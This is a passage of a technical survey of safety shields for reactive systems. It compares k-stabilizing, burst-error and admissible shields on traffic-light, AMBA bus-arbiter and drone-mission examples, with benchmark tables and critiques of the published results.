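The second test used an arbiter for AMBA, ARM's standard for connecting the components of a chip through a shared bus. The arbiter decides which component may use the bus, and it starts an access by setting its output s to 1. The rule concerns locked bursts, which are uninterrupted transfers of four items. After a locked burst starts, no other access may start until a ready signal R has been 1 four times, counting the step in which the burst started.

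Bloem and colleagues planted a bug in an arbiter for two components. When a burst starts, the arbiter acts as if R were 1 without checking. If R is 0, it treats the burst as over one step too early. The table shows one such burst. The third column gives the number of ready signals still outstanding before each step according to the rule, and the fourth gives the arbiter's count.

| Step | R | Outstanding (rule) | Outstanding (arbiter) | s from arbiter | s from shield |
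|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | idle | idle | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | idle | 1 (error) | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | idle | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | idle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | idle | idle | 0 | 0 |

At step 7, the arbiter starts a new burst while the old one still needs one more ready signal, and the shield blocks the new burst. This is the only deviation, so the shield meets the limit of k = 1. But the arbiter continues as if the new burst had started and waits for it to finish, so no burst can start during steps 8 to 10 although the bus is free. The two counts do not agree again until step 11. The limit k applies only to how long the outputs differ, and the design's internal state can be out of step with what the shield let through for longer than that.

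This shield was also small, with 4 latches and 77 gates after optimization.

The researchers planted all three bugs used in the tests at the crossing and on the bus. The safety guarantee follows from the game and holds for every design, so it does not depend on these tests. The tests show that the shields recover as intended from these bugs, and the bus trace reveals a side effect that the definition of k does not cover. They cannot show how often real bugs produce isolated errors, which the time limit assumes when k is greater than 1. The more difficult parts of the method also remain untested, because both shields were 1-stabilizing and so never had a recovery phase longer than one step and could not enter fail-safe mode.

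### Ten common kinds of rule

For a broader test, Bloem and colleagues took ten properties from a catalogue of patterns that often occur in formal specifications. Some contain liveness requirements, such as "p must hold eventually", which a shield cannot enforce as they stand. The researchers therefore replaced "eventually" with "within b steps", which gives a safety property that a finite trace can violate. If p is an output, a shield can wait until the last permitted step and then make p true.

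Synthesis took at most 0.34 seconds for the seven patterns without a deadline. For the other three, synthesis time grew with the deadline at very different rates. The table gives the largest deadline tested for two of them and all three deadlines for the last.

| Property | Deadline b | States | Time (seconds) | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p holds eventually | 256 | 259 | 33 | 134 |
| q never holds, or p eventually follows some q | 256 | 259 | 34 | 890 |
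| once q holds, p must hold before r does | 12 | 14 | 5.4 | 2,901 |
| once q holds, p must hold before r does | 14 | 16 | 38 | 6,020 |
| once q holds, p must hold before r does | 16 | 18 | 377 | 13,140 |

For the last property, four more states increased the time seventyfold, and a specification with 18 states took more than ten times as long as others with 259. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of states that the monitor must track after an error, which is large for this property and small for the other two. An engineer therefore cannot estimate this time from the size of the specification alone. The 2015 results for these patterns include the time and the circuit size but not k, so they do not show how long the shields would take to recover.

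### The bus arbiter and the missing values of k

The final experiment was a stress test with nine combinations of guarantees from the AMBA specification. Bloem and colleagues stopped each attempt after an hour.

| Guarantees | States | Inputs | Outputs | Smallest k | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
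| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 65 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 | 6 | not found | over 3,600 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 242 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 | 7 | not found | over 3,600 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 3 | 6 | not found | over 3,600 |

Six of the nine searches succeeded, with k at 1 or 2. Bloem and colleagues attributed the three failures to the large numbers of states and signals. They expected this to matter little in practice, because a system's critical rules are usually few and simple. But of two combinations in the table with 12 states each, one took 0.1 seconds and the other did not finish. The second has more than twice as many outputs, which may explain part of the difference.

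The 2017 results suggest another explanation. Könighofer and colleagues report that no k-stabilizing shield exists for any of the three unfinished combinations. If so, a faster computer would not have helped, because the search would have kept raising k forever. Using the Büchi game, they computed admissible shields for all three in 45 to 432 seconds on the same type of machine. For the other six combinations, the 2017 and 2015 tables give identical times for shields with a fail-safe mode. The 2017 table probably reprints the 2015 times, so it does not show whether the Büchi game is faster than the search when a k exists.

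A third set of results contradicts this explanation for one of the combinations. *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (Wu, Zeng and Wang, 2016) reran the 2015 method without the one-hour limit. For guarantees 1, 2, 4 and 5, it reports a k-stabilizing shield with 101 states after 3,993 seconds, less than seven minutes past the original limit. Both papers list 12 states for this specification. If they used the same automata, one result must be wrong. The published figures do not show which, although an existing shield is easier to check than a claim that none can exist.

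Wu, Zeng and Wang also tested whether each shield could handle a second error immediately after the first. The shield for this disputed combination could not, and neither could those for the three combinations with k = 2 in the table.

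## 2016: shields that cope with bursts of errors

Two errors in quick succession can put a k-stabilizing shield into fail-safe mode permanently. Wu, Zeng and Wang object in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* that the shield may then ignore the design. A shield for a bus arbiter, for example, could keep refusing every request.

Even rare errors can occur in bursts. *Safety Guards* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2017) defines a burst error as a contiguous sequence of errors and names radiation interference and memory failure as causes. For example, a fault that lasts three clock cycles may corrupt three outputs in a row after years without an error. The 2016 burst-error shield has no fail-safe mode and keeps following the design no matter how many errors occur.

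### One burst, two shields

Wu and colleagues illustrate the objection with a small rule that has one input, i, and two outputs, written as two digits. Its automaton starts in q₀ and has one other safe state, q₁. The table lists the legal outputs and the states they lead to. Any other output leads to the unsafe state.

| State | i = 0 | i = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 00 or 10 → q₀; 01 → q₁ | any output → q₁ |
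| q₁ | 10 → q₀; 01 → q₁ | 01, 10 or 11 → q₁ |

They compare a 2-stabilizing shield with their own on a design that outputs 11 at steps 3 and 4, when i = 0.

| Step | i | Design | 2-stabilizing shield | Burst-error shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 0 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 (error) | 01 | 01 |
| 4 | 0 | 11 (error) | 01 | 01 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
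| 6 | 0 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 00 | 01 | 00 |
| 8 | 0 | 00 | 01 | 00 |

The error at step 4 falls within the first error's recovery phase, so the 2-stabilizing shield enters fail-safe mode. From then on it outputs 01 whatever the design does. The burst-error shield corrects the same two outputs and copies the design from step 5 on.

Wu and colleagues report that no 1-stabilizing shield exists for this rule, but the automaton they print has one. That shield replaces every wrong output with 10, which is legal in both states for either input. If i = 0, this leads to q₀, which is neutral like the all-red state at the traffic crossing, because every output that is legal from q₁ is also legal from q₀ and leads to the same state. If i = 1, every legal output leads to q₁, so the design must be in q₁. Either way, the shield can let the next correct output through unchanged.

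A 1-stabilizing shield never enters fail-safe mode, so this one would also have stopped deviating at step 5. Either the printed automaton differs from the one Wu and colleagues used, or their result for k = 1 is wrong. The objection still applies to rules that need a k of 2 or more, including several for the AMBA bus arbiter.

### Replacing errors with guesses

The new algorithm builds one safety game from two monitors and solves it once, without searching for k. The correctness monitor ensures safety. It is a copy of the specification automaton that reads the shield's outputs. The error-avoiding monitor determines when the shield must copy the design and when it must deviate. It contains a violation monitor like the one from 2015, but without a counter or a fail-safe state.

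The algorithm builds the violation monitor by removing every edge to the unsafe state:

1. Copy the specification automaton.
2. Redirect an edge that leads to the unsafe state to a new guess state. This state stands for all the safe states that the design could have reached with a different output under the same input.
3. Give the guess state the outgoing edges of all the states it stands for.
4. If two of these edges have the same label, merge them into one edge to a state that stands for both targets.
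5. If one of the merged targets is unsafe, treat the merged edge as another edge to the unsafe state and return to step 2. Stop when no such edges remain.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with a bus rule. If the bus is not ready at one step, no transmission may start at the next. The input R is 1 when the bus is ready, and the output S is 1 when a transmission starts. The automaton needs two safe states, "free" if R was 1 at the last step and "busy" if it was 0. The only wrong output is S = 1 in the busy state.

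The algorithm redirects this edge to a guess state that stands for both free and busy. It then merges the edges that leave the guess state.

| R | S | From free | From busy | Next state of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | free | free | free |
| 0 | 0 | busy | busy | busy |
| 1 | 1 | free | unsafe | new guess state: free |
| 0 | 1 | busy | unsafe | new guess state: busy |

In the last two rows, one of the merged targets is unsafe, so the algorithm replaces it with the state that S = 0 would have led to. After that, no edge leads to the unsafe state, and the monitor is complete.

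The error-avoiding monitor also contains the deviation monitor from 2015. The shield loses the game if it breaks the rule or if it deviates when the violation monitor enters an original state or a merged state with only safe members. It also loses if it copies the design when the violation monitor enters a guess state. Wu and colleagues name the Hamming distance, the number of output signals that differ, as their measure of deviation, but these conditions only test whether the outputs differ at all.

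A winning play must satisfy both monitors, so the winning region of the full game lies inside W₁ × W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the winning regions of the separate games for each monitor. The tool computes W₁ and W₂ first and then searches only their product. This product is often close to the full game's winning region, because both monitors come from the same automaton.

### Doubt counts against the design

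Under the 2015 monitor's principle of "innocent until proved guilty", an output counts as an error only if it is wrong from every tracked state. In the 2016 monitor, if an output is wrong from any tracked state, the edge leads to a guess state and the shield must change the output, even if it is legal from other tracked states.

The bus rule shows the effect. In the trace below, the bus is not ready at step 0 and ready from then on.

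| Step | R | S from design | S under the 2015 rule | S under the 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (error) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The start at step 2 is legal because the bus was ready at step 1. The 2015 monitor uses the input to determine that the automaton must be in the free state, so it accepts the start. In Wu and colleagues' construction for this example, the 2016 monitor still tracks busy as a possible state too, which forces the shield to block the start. Splitting the redirected edge by the value of R would avoid this delay, but not the delays that arise when the design's position is truly uncertain.

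Wu and colleagues state that their shield recovers instantaneously. It does in their trace because the first output after the burst is 10, which is legal from both q₀ and q₁ and leads to q₀ from either, but it does not recover instantaneously for every design. For example, a design might make only the error at step 3 and then output 00, as if it had output 10 at step 3 and moved to q₀. The table compares their shield with the 1-stabilizing shield that always substitutes 10.

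| Step | i | Design | 1-stabilizing shield | Burst-error shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 11 (error) | 10 | 01 |
| 4 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 10 |

At step 4, the burst-error shield must deviate because its output of 01 at step 3 led to q₁, where 00 is illegal. At step 5, its own outputs have led back to q₀, so 00 would be safe. But the monitor still tracks both q₀ and q₁, and 00 is wrong from q₁, so the shield must deviate again. The monitor then tracks the same two states, and the deviation continues for as long as i stays at 0 and the design repeats 00.

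The diagram of the finished shield fits this result. Of its five states, only the starting state passes 00 when i = 0, and the other four change it to 10.

The same conditions would also cause longer delays at the traffic crossing. In the earlier trace, the 2015 shield deviated only at step 7 during the highway's green phase. A burst-error shield built this way would also block the controller's gr at steps 8 and 9, because gr is illegal from the tracked state F. It could not copy the controller again until step 10, when the controller outputs rr. If the green phase were longer, the shield would block all of it.

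### What the benchmarks show

Wu and colleagues ran both methods on 27 specifications. In 13 of them, the k-stabilizing shield could already handle bursts. These include the traffic lights, a Toyota engine benchmark, a set of brake and engine rules, and all nine rules based on common specification patterns. The other 14 are combinations of guarantees for the AMBA bus arbiter. In four of these, the k-stabilizing shield needed at least one more step after an error before it could handle another, and in ten it needed at least two.

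The table shows a selection. The second column gives the number of states in the specification, and "k" and "burst" stand for the two kinds of shield.

| Specification | States | k-stabilizing shield handles bursts? | Shield states (k / burst) | Seconds (k / burst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 4 | yes | 7 / 7 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| p holds within 512 steps | 515 | yes | 515 / 515 | 509.1 / 54.4 |
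| once q holds, p before r, within 12 steps | 14 | yes | 753 / 27,338 | 6.3 / 1,414.5 |
| AMBA 1, 2, 4 | 8 | no, 1 more step | 61 / 78 | 6.3 / 2.2 |
| AMBA 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | no, 1 more step | 370 / 1,405 | 191.8 / 61.8 |
| AMBA 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | no, 1 more step | 101 / 253 | 3,992.9 / 472.9 |
| AMBA 4, 5, 6 | 26 | no, 2 more steps | 252 / 205 | 117.9 / 26.4 |
| AMBA 5, 6, 10 | 31 | no, 2 more steps | 329 / 396 | 9.8 / 31.4 |

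The burst-error shield was larger than the k-stabilizing shield in 16 cases, the same size in ten and smaller in one. In the third row, the worst case, it has 36 times as many states and took over 200 times as long to build, even though the k-stabilizing shield already handled bursts there. Its size also depends on which winning strategy the solver finds. Without the optimization, the tool produced a shield with 95,357 states for the same rule.

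Synthesis was faster with the new method in 12 cases, slower in 12 and equally fast in three. Some of the gains have little to do with bursts. For the rule that p must hold within 512 steps, the new method took 511 seconds without the optimization, almost exactly as long as the old one, so the gain came from the optimization. For AMBA guarantees 1, 2, 4 and 5, the optimization saved only six seconds, so most of that gain must have another cause, possibly that the new method solves a single game instead of one for each k. Wu and colleagues report that the optimization significantly reduced synthesis time in almost all cases, but it made synthesis slightly slower in eight of the 27.

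These experiments do not measure how often or how long either shield deviates. The new shields count as handling bursts because they have no fail-safe mode. In a second example, from 2017, Wu and colleagues describe a car whose throttle stays open for two steps although the driver is pressing the brake after the accelerator. The shield closes the throttle at both steps and then copies the system again. But the rule allows only one output in that situation, so the shield never has to predict which correct output the system would have produced.

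### Resetting the counter instead

The 2015 paper by Bloem and colleagues already mentioned a simpler way to remove fail-safe mode, which is to set the counter back to k when a second error occurs during recovery. The shield then treats the second error like any other. For k = 2 and errors at steps 3 and 4, it may deviate at steps 3, 4 and 5 and must copy the design from step 6 onward, unless another error occurs. In general, n consecutive errors allow at most n + k − 1 consecutive deviations.

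The reset makes the game harder for the shield to win. In fail-safe mode, the shield only has to satisfy the specification, which it can always do from inside the winning region. With the reset, it must also recover within k steps from every later error, from whatever state its earlier corrections led to. Bloem and colleagues point out that a k-stabilizing shield is more likely to exist under the assumption that no second error occurs during recovery.

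Wu and colleagues compare their shield only with the fail-safe version, so their results do not show how many of the 14 bus specifications the reset would have been enough for. Where the reset is enough, it resolves their objection and keeps a time limit, which the burst-error shield lacks.

### How long a deviation may last

Pandya and Wakankar (2019) explain in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* that no shield can limit every run of deviations to k steps, because a design that makes more than k errors in a row may force the shield to deviate at each of them. A limit can therefore apply only to the steps after the errors stop. In their formulation, a k-stabilizing shield without fail-safe mode may deviate for as long as the errors last and then for at most k more steps. This allows one more step than the 2015 definition, which counts the step of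 the error as one of the k.

For the burst-error shield, they specify no limit. At each step, their shield chooses a safe output that differs from the design's output in as few signals as possible. It does not have to deviate when the design's output is merely suspect. At the traffic crossing, it would pass the correct gr at step 8.

Choosing the smallest change at each step can still lead to more deviation later. If the controller outputs gg while the farm road has green, the shield picks rg over rr because rg changes one light instead of two. As in the earlier comparison, it may then have to deviate again.

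Ties can be worse, because the choice between equally close outputs can determine whether the shield ever stops deviating. In Wu and colleagues' example, suppose the automaton is in q₁ after a correction and the design outputs 00 from then on. Both 01 and 10 differ from 00 in one signal. A shield that always picks 10 can copy the design one step later, but one that always picks 01 keeps the automaton in q₁ and deviates forever. Pandya and Wakankar measured a worst-case delay of 0 cycles after the errors stopped for one such shield, but that result concerns a different rule.

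A burst-error shield therefore guarantees safety at every step and leaves the design's output unchanged until the first error. It keeps responding to the design after any number of errors, but it does not guarantee that its output will match the design's again within any fixed time, even after a single error. No shield could guarantee this for the rule with two permanent branches.

The 2019 version needs far less memory. To find the safe output closest to the design's, a shield only has to track its own position in the specification, not the positions the design might be in. For the rule that took 27,338 states in 2016, Pandya and Wakankar built a shield with 14 states, as many as the specification has. None of the shields they built this way for the 2016 benchmarks has more states than its specification.

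### k errors or k steps

Research on fault-tolerant systems also uses a number k to describe recovery, but there it limits the number of faults. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) calls a system k-resilient if it can recover from groups of up to k faults any number of times, as long as it has enough time without faults between the groups. The definition uses a game between the controller and an opponent that can inject up to k faults. The controller must stay within a set of good states until the first fault and then return to that set. Once it has returned, the opponent may again inject up to k faults.

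They illustrate the benefit with an aircraft that flies for 20 hours, suffers a fault every 10 hours on average and needs 36 seconds to repair one. If it can tolerate three faults per flight, the chance of exceeding that limit is 14.3%. If it can tolerate three faults in close succession, and the count resets once they are repaired, the chance is 2 × 10⁻⁷%. The calculation assumes independent faults, but a burst with a single cause, such as radiation, would make close faults much more likely.

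*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes the same idea for systems that rely on assumptions about their environment. Such a system must keep its guarantees as long as at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between sufficiently long periods without any. An automated analysis can find the largest possible k. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a delivery robot's specification assumes that the robot's position changes as it requested. The specification's author expected the robot to tolerate one violation, but the analysis found that it could tolerate five. *Specifiable robustness in reactive synthesis* (2022) lets the user state such limits directly, for example that the system misreads its inputs for at most k consecutive steps. The user can separately specify how the system should recover.

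In 2015, Bloem and colleagues distinguished their k, which limits the length of recovery, from the k in k-resilience, which limits the number of errors in a burst. A k-resilient system may lose its guarantees after k + 1 faults close together, whereas a shield pushed past its limit stays safe and can lose only its limit on deviation.

| | Errors allowed close together | Limit on recovery | If more errors occur |
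|---|---|---|---|
| k-stabilizing shield with fail-safe mode | 1 per recovery phase | k steps, counting the error | safe, but no limit on deviation from then on |
| k-stabilizing shield with counter reset | any number | k steps, counting the last error | does not apply |
| Burst-error shield | any number | none | does not apply |
| k-resilient system | k | finite, but not fixed in advance | guarantees may fail |

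The counter reset gives a shield the strongest combination, but only for rules that allow recovery within a fixed time after every error. For other rules, recovery depends on what the design does next. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* presents admissible shields as a way to handle these other rules while also tolerating errors at any frequency, including during recovery.

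## 2016: admissible shields, for when recovery cannot be forced

No k-stabilizing shield works for the rule with two permanent branches, but that rule is an artificial example. Humphrey and colleagues ran into the same problem in a practical task, planning missions for surveillance drones. In a paper first published in 2016, they introduced the admissible shield, which forces recovery where it can and otherwise relies on the design's help to recover.

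### A drone that falls behind its planner

In their scenario, a human operator gives high-level orders, such as to monitor a certain location, and planning software turns them into waypoints, one per time step. The operator and the planner together are the design. The shield sits between them and the drone's autopilot and can replace a waypoint before the drone flies to it. The inputs are signals from two ground sensors and a low-battery warning. The map has 15 waypoints, named loc1 to loc15, and the mission has six rules:

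1. The drone may fly only between directly connected waypoints.
2. It may not stay where communication is unreliable.
3. It must leave a restricted zone, where flight might be dangerous, within two time steps.
4. It may not visit locations on a possible adversary's path more than once in any three time steps.
5. If a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone should visit a waypoint assigned to that sensor within seven steps.
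6. Once its battery is low, it should return to the landing site at loc14 within ten steps.

A waypoint may be wrong because a tired or busy operator forgot a rule, because the planner has a bug or ignores the rules by design, or because faulty software or a poor radio link corrupted a message.

In the episode Humphrey and colleagues describe, the drone is at loc3 when the operator orders it to monitor loc12, which lies in the restricted zone. The planner sends it to loc11 and loc12 and then tells it to loiter at loc12. Loitering would break rule 3, so the shield sends the drone to loc15 instead. The planner carries on as if the drone were still at loc12.

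| Planner's command | Shield's command | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| loc11 | loc11 | legal |
| loc12 | loc12 | legal |
| loc12 (error) | loc15 | the drone must leave the zone |
| loc13 | loc14 | loc15 has no direct connection to loc13 |
| loc12 | loc15 | loc14 has no direct connection to loc12 |
| loc13 | loc14 | loc15 has no direct connection to loc13 |

The last two rows can repeat forever. The planner makes only one error, but the drone is always one flight behind the planner's assumed position. Each later command would be legal if the drone were at that position.

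If the operator happens to order a loiter at loc13 while the drone is at loc14, the planner sends loc13 again. The drone can reach loc13 in one flight, so the shield passes the command on. From then on, the drone's actual position matches the one the planner uses.

Humphrey and colleagues conclude from the episode that no k-stabilizing shield exists for this mission. A single run cannot prove this, because another shield might have kept the drone at loc14, if the rules allow waiting there, and met the planner on its next visit to loc13. The map gives a better argument. The waypoints loc12 to loc15 form a ring in which each waypoint connects to its two neighbours but not to the one opposite. While the drone is at a different waypoint on the ring from the planner, the planner can always command the waypoint opposite the drone, by moving one step or loitering, and the drone cannot get there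 in one flight. Rule 3 limits how long the planner can loiter at loc12, so a shield that waits might still catch up on this ring. On a similar ring outside the zone, a drone that stayed on the ring could never catch up.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* models an operator on a similar mission who checks the camera images at each waypoint and orders another loiter if they are poor. In one analysis, a rested operator gets good images 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high workload, and the two workloads are equally likely. This operator would order another loiter after 15% of attempts, and a tired one would do so more often. These percentages are assumed, not measured, but they show how a helpful loiter can arise from ordinary work, even if the operator doesn't know about the shield.

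### Every future or some future

To define what the new shield guarantees, Humphrey and colleagues divide a run with one error into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | In the drone episode |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | the design makes no error | loc11, loc12 |
| Misstep | the design produces one wrong output | the order to loiter at loc12 |
| Deviation | the design behaves legally again, but the shield may still deviate | the commands that follow |
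| Final | the shield copies the design | from the loiter at loc13 onward |

As in the 2017 definition of k-stabilizing shields, the misstep is a transmission error, so the design continues as if it had sent some correct output. The two main definitions differ in which intended outputs and continuations the shield must be able to handle.

A shield *adversarially* k-stabilizes a trace (the papers write "adversely") if the deviation phase after a misstep lasts at most k steps for every correct output that may have been intended and every legal continuation. It *collaboratively* k-stabilizes the trace if this holds for at least one such output and at least one legal continuation. At the traffic crossing, a shield that responds to each error with rr recovers in every future. In the drone episode, the shield recovers only in some futures, such as when the operator loiters at the right moment.

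Here k has a slightly different meaning than in 2015. It covers only the deviation phase, and the formula allows the shield to replace k + 1 outputs, including the wrong one. A shield that is 1-stabilizing under the 2015 definition is therefore 0-stabilizing under this one.

The journal version by Könighofer and colleagues changes the collaborative definition. The table shows which choices of the design each version covers.

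| Definition | Wrong output | Output the design meant | Behaviour during deviation | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2016 | every | every | every | every |
| Collaborative, 2016 | every | some | some | every |
| Collaborative, 2017 | every | every | some | some |

In the 2016 version, the design has to help only until the deviation phase ends. After that, the shield must be able to copy whatever legal outputs follow, so matching the design's output for one step by chance does not count as recovery. The 2017 version drops this requirement, but the shield must now be able to recover whichever correct output was intended. This is too strict for the rule with two permanent branches, because a shield that has taken one branch can never rejoin a design that was meant to take the other. The 2016 wording fits the 2017 algorithm better, because under the 2017 wording that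 rule has no admissible shield, although the algorithm would still produce one.

A single k for all traces is a crude measure, because the worst error determines it. A 3-stabilizing shield may take three steps to recover even from an error that another shield could handle in one. Humphrey and colleagues therefore call a shield *adversarially subgame optimal* if, for each trace, it achieves the smallest k that any shield could achieve for that trace. In game theory, a subgame is the rest of a game from a given point on.

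The matching definition for collaborative shields appears to contain a slip. As printed, a shield is collaboratively subgame optimal if it collaboratively k-stabilizes each trace and no other shield *adversely* does so in fewer steps. But where recovery cannot be forced, no shield adversarially stabilizes the trace in any number of steps, so every k would count as optimal, even if another shield needed fewer steps of help. The definition makes sense with "collaboratively" in place of "adversely". The journal version also has "adversely".

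The slip does no damage, because both papers separately require the smallest k when they define the admissible shield. For each trace, an admissible shield meets one of two conditions:

- If some shield can adversarially stabilize the trace, the admissible shield does so too, with the smallest possible k.
- If no shield can, it collaboratively stabilizes the trace with the smallest possible k.

Collaborative stabilization still leaves a gap because it concerns only the continuations that lead to the fastest recovery. If the design does something else, the shield can do anything next, as long as its outputs are safe. For example, it could try to catch up once and then let the drone wander. Admissibility, an idea from game theory, rules this out.

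### Strategies that keep trying

In this example, a shield and a design are out of sync. In each time step, the design either waits or moves on, and the shield observes which before acting. If the design waits, the shield can catch up in that same step. A prompt strategy catches up the first time the design waits, a hesitant one only when the design waits for a second step in a row, and an idle one never does. The table shows when each strategy recovers.

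| What the design does | Prompt | Hesitant | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| never waits | never | never | never |
| waits only at step 3 | step 3 | never | never |
| waits from step 3 onward | step 3 | step 4 | never |

All three strategies fail against a design that never waits, so their worst cases are equally bad. But the prompt strategy never recovers later than the other two and sometimes recovers sooner, so in game theory terms it *dominates* them. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy dominates it.

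Humphrey and colleagues compare shield strategies by distance, the number of steps until the recovery phase ends, or infinity if it never does. One strategy dominates another if its distance is never greater, whatever the state of the game and the opponent's behaviour, and is smaller in at least one case. Because the comparison includes states in the middle of a recovery, a shield with an admissible strategy cannot stop trying to recover after one failed attempt.

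Basset, Jecker and colleagues (2018) credit Dietmar Berwanger with starting the study of admissibility in games on graphs. Humphrey and colleagues took their method from Marco Faella, who asked how a player should act in a position from which it cannot force a win. Ordinary game solving treats all strategies from such a position as equally bad. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, illustrates the problem with a game that a player wins by returning to a certain state infinitely often. From that state, the player can give up or hand the move to an opponent, who can send the play back or end it. The player cannot force a win, but handing over the move is better because the opponent might send the play back every time.

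Faella also considered the simpler criterion of maximizing the chance of winning against an opponent who moves at random. In this game, a random opponent will eventually end the play, so the chance of winning is zero with either option and the criterion can't separate them. Dominance does separate them, without assuming anything about how the opponent behaves.

Faella proved that a strategy is admissible if and only if it wins from every point it reaches where a win can be forced, and can still win with the opponent's help from every point it reaches where that help would be enough. These two properties correspond closely to the two conditions for an admissible shield.

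Faella's theorem, however, applies to games with only two results, winning and losing. When speed matters, as in the distance Humphrey and colleagues use, dominance no longer guarantees either condition.

An admissible shield may give up a certain recovery to gamble on a faster one. Suppose it can either force recovery in five steps or take a route that leads to recovery in one step if the design helps and never otherwise. The safe route does not dominate the gamble, because the gamble is faster when the design helps, so both are admissible by distance. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies this effect in games where a player tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost. In one example, a robot on a grid can reach its goal within 5 moves if another agent cooperates, or with certainty within 12 by going around. Some admissible strategies do not commit to the detour.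 Muvvala and colleagues call this over-optimism and propose *admissible winning* strategies, which are admissible and also force success wherever they can.

Dominance also does not always favour the faster of two uncertain routes. Suppose the shield must first choose between a near position, from which it needs the design to wait once, and a far position, from which it needs two waits. The opponent's moves can depend on the shield's position, so one possible opponent waits only if the shield chooses the far position. Against that opponent, the far position leads to recovery and the near one does not, so neither choice dominates the other. Muvvala and colleagues prove a condition for admissibility that gives the same result in their games. While success cannot be forced, every strategy that keeps it possible meets the condition, however high the cost.

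Humphrey and colleagues describe an admissible strategy as one that recovers at least as fast as any other if the design cooperates. Dominance alone does not guarantee this. An admissible shield needs the explicit conditions on k to rule out risky or slow recovery strategies, and it needs dominance to keep trying to recover when its first attempt fails.

### Safety without cooperation

The shield needs help only to recover quickly. Its safety guarantee, like a k-stabilizing shield's, holds for every input and every design output, because the algorithm looks for the fastest recovery only among safe moves. In the drone episode, the shield may never catch up with the planner, but it will still keep the drone from staying in the restricted zone for too long.

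Like every shield, an admissible shield exists only if the rules are achievable. For example, no controller could guarantee rule 6 if the drone started eleven flights from the landing site and the battery warning could come at the first step. If the rules are achievable, the shield can always win the safety game, because it copies the design until the first error and can then extend the recovery phase for as long as necessary. The drone mission therefore has an admissible shield even if it has no k-stabilizing one.

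An admissible shield also does not need the 2015 assumption that errors are rare. It has no fail-safe mode, so if another error occurs during recovery, it keeps trying to recover. The monitor may then have to track more states, which can make recovery harder because the shield has less information about which state the design is in. The 2016 definitions describe runs with a single error, so the ability to handle further errors comes from the construction. The 2017 definitions allow any number of errors.

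### Whether designs cooperate

Humphrey and colleagues assume "that systems generally have cooperative behavior with respect to the shield". They explain that the deviation ends if the system chooses certain outputs. The assumption therefore combines two claims, that such outputs exist and that the system will choose them. The algorithm can check the first from the rules, but the second depends on the system, which the method treats as a black box.

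Faella gives two reasons to doubt that a real opponent is as hostile as the one in a game. Many games model situations that are not competitive, such as an operating system scheduling applications, where the opponent may behave randomly or even helpfully. Other games give the opponent more moves than it has in reality. Both reasons apply to shields. An arbiter on a chip is not designed to keep its shield in recovery, and many sequences of outputs that the game allows may never occur in practice.

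A design can prevent its shield from recovering without being adversarial. In the drone example, the operator moves between loc12 and loc13 because the mission changes. If a patrol schedule required the same movement, the planner would never loiter, and the drone could fly back and forth between loc14 and loc15 indefinitely. Such regular behaviour is common in machines. For the three combinations of AMBA bus rules on which the 2015 search failed, Könighofer and colleagues report that admissible shields without a fail-safe mode can recover from errors in 2 or 5 steps with the arbiter's help. These are best-case figures and do not show how often an actual arbiter would help.

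Recovery is easier when the design is partly random. Suppose that at any time, whatever has happened before, the design's next l outputs let the shield recover with probability at least p. The probability that the deviation outlasts n blocks of l outputs is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, so the deviation ends with probability 1, although its length has no fixed limit. Its expected length is at most l/p steps. If a single loiter is enough and the operator orders one 15% of the time, the drone catches up after fewer than seven commands on average.

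The calculation assumes that recovery always remains possible. On the drone's map, a missed chance only delays recovery, because the operator can always loiter later. But under the rule with two permanent branches, a single unhelpful output can make recovery impossible. An engineer who relies on an admissible shield should therefore check whether the design can still help after failing once. The engineer cannot learn this from the value of k for collaborative recovery, which describes only the best case.

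When the premise fails completely, the shield still enforces every rule, does not interfere with the design before its first error, and recovers within the smallest possible k wherever recovery can be forced. Where it cannot be forced, the shield can deviate from the design forever, and any good behaviour that the rules do not mention may be lost. This matters little if the design is hostile, because such a design could behave badly within the rules anyway, and copying its outputs would have no value. The loss is greatest for users whose design is not hostile but happens never to behave in a way that lets the shield recover.

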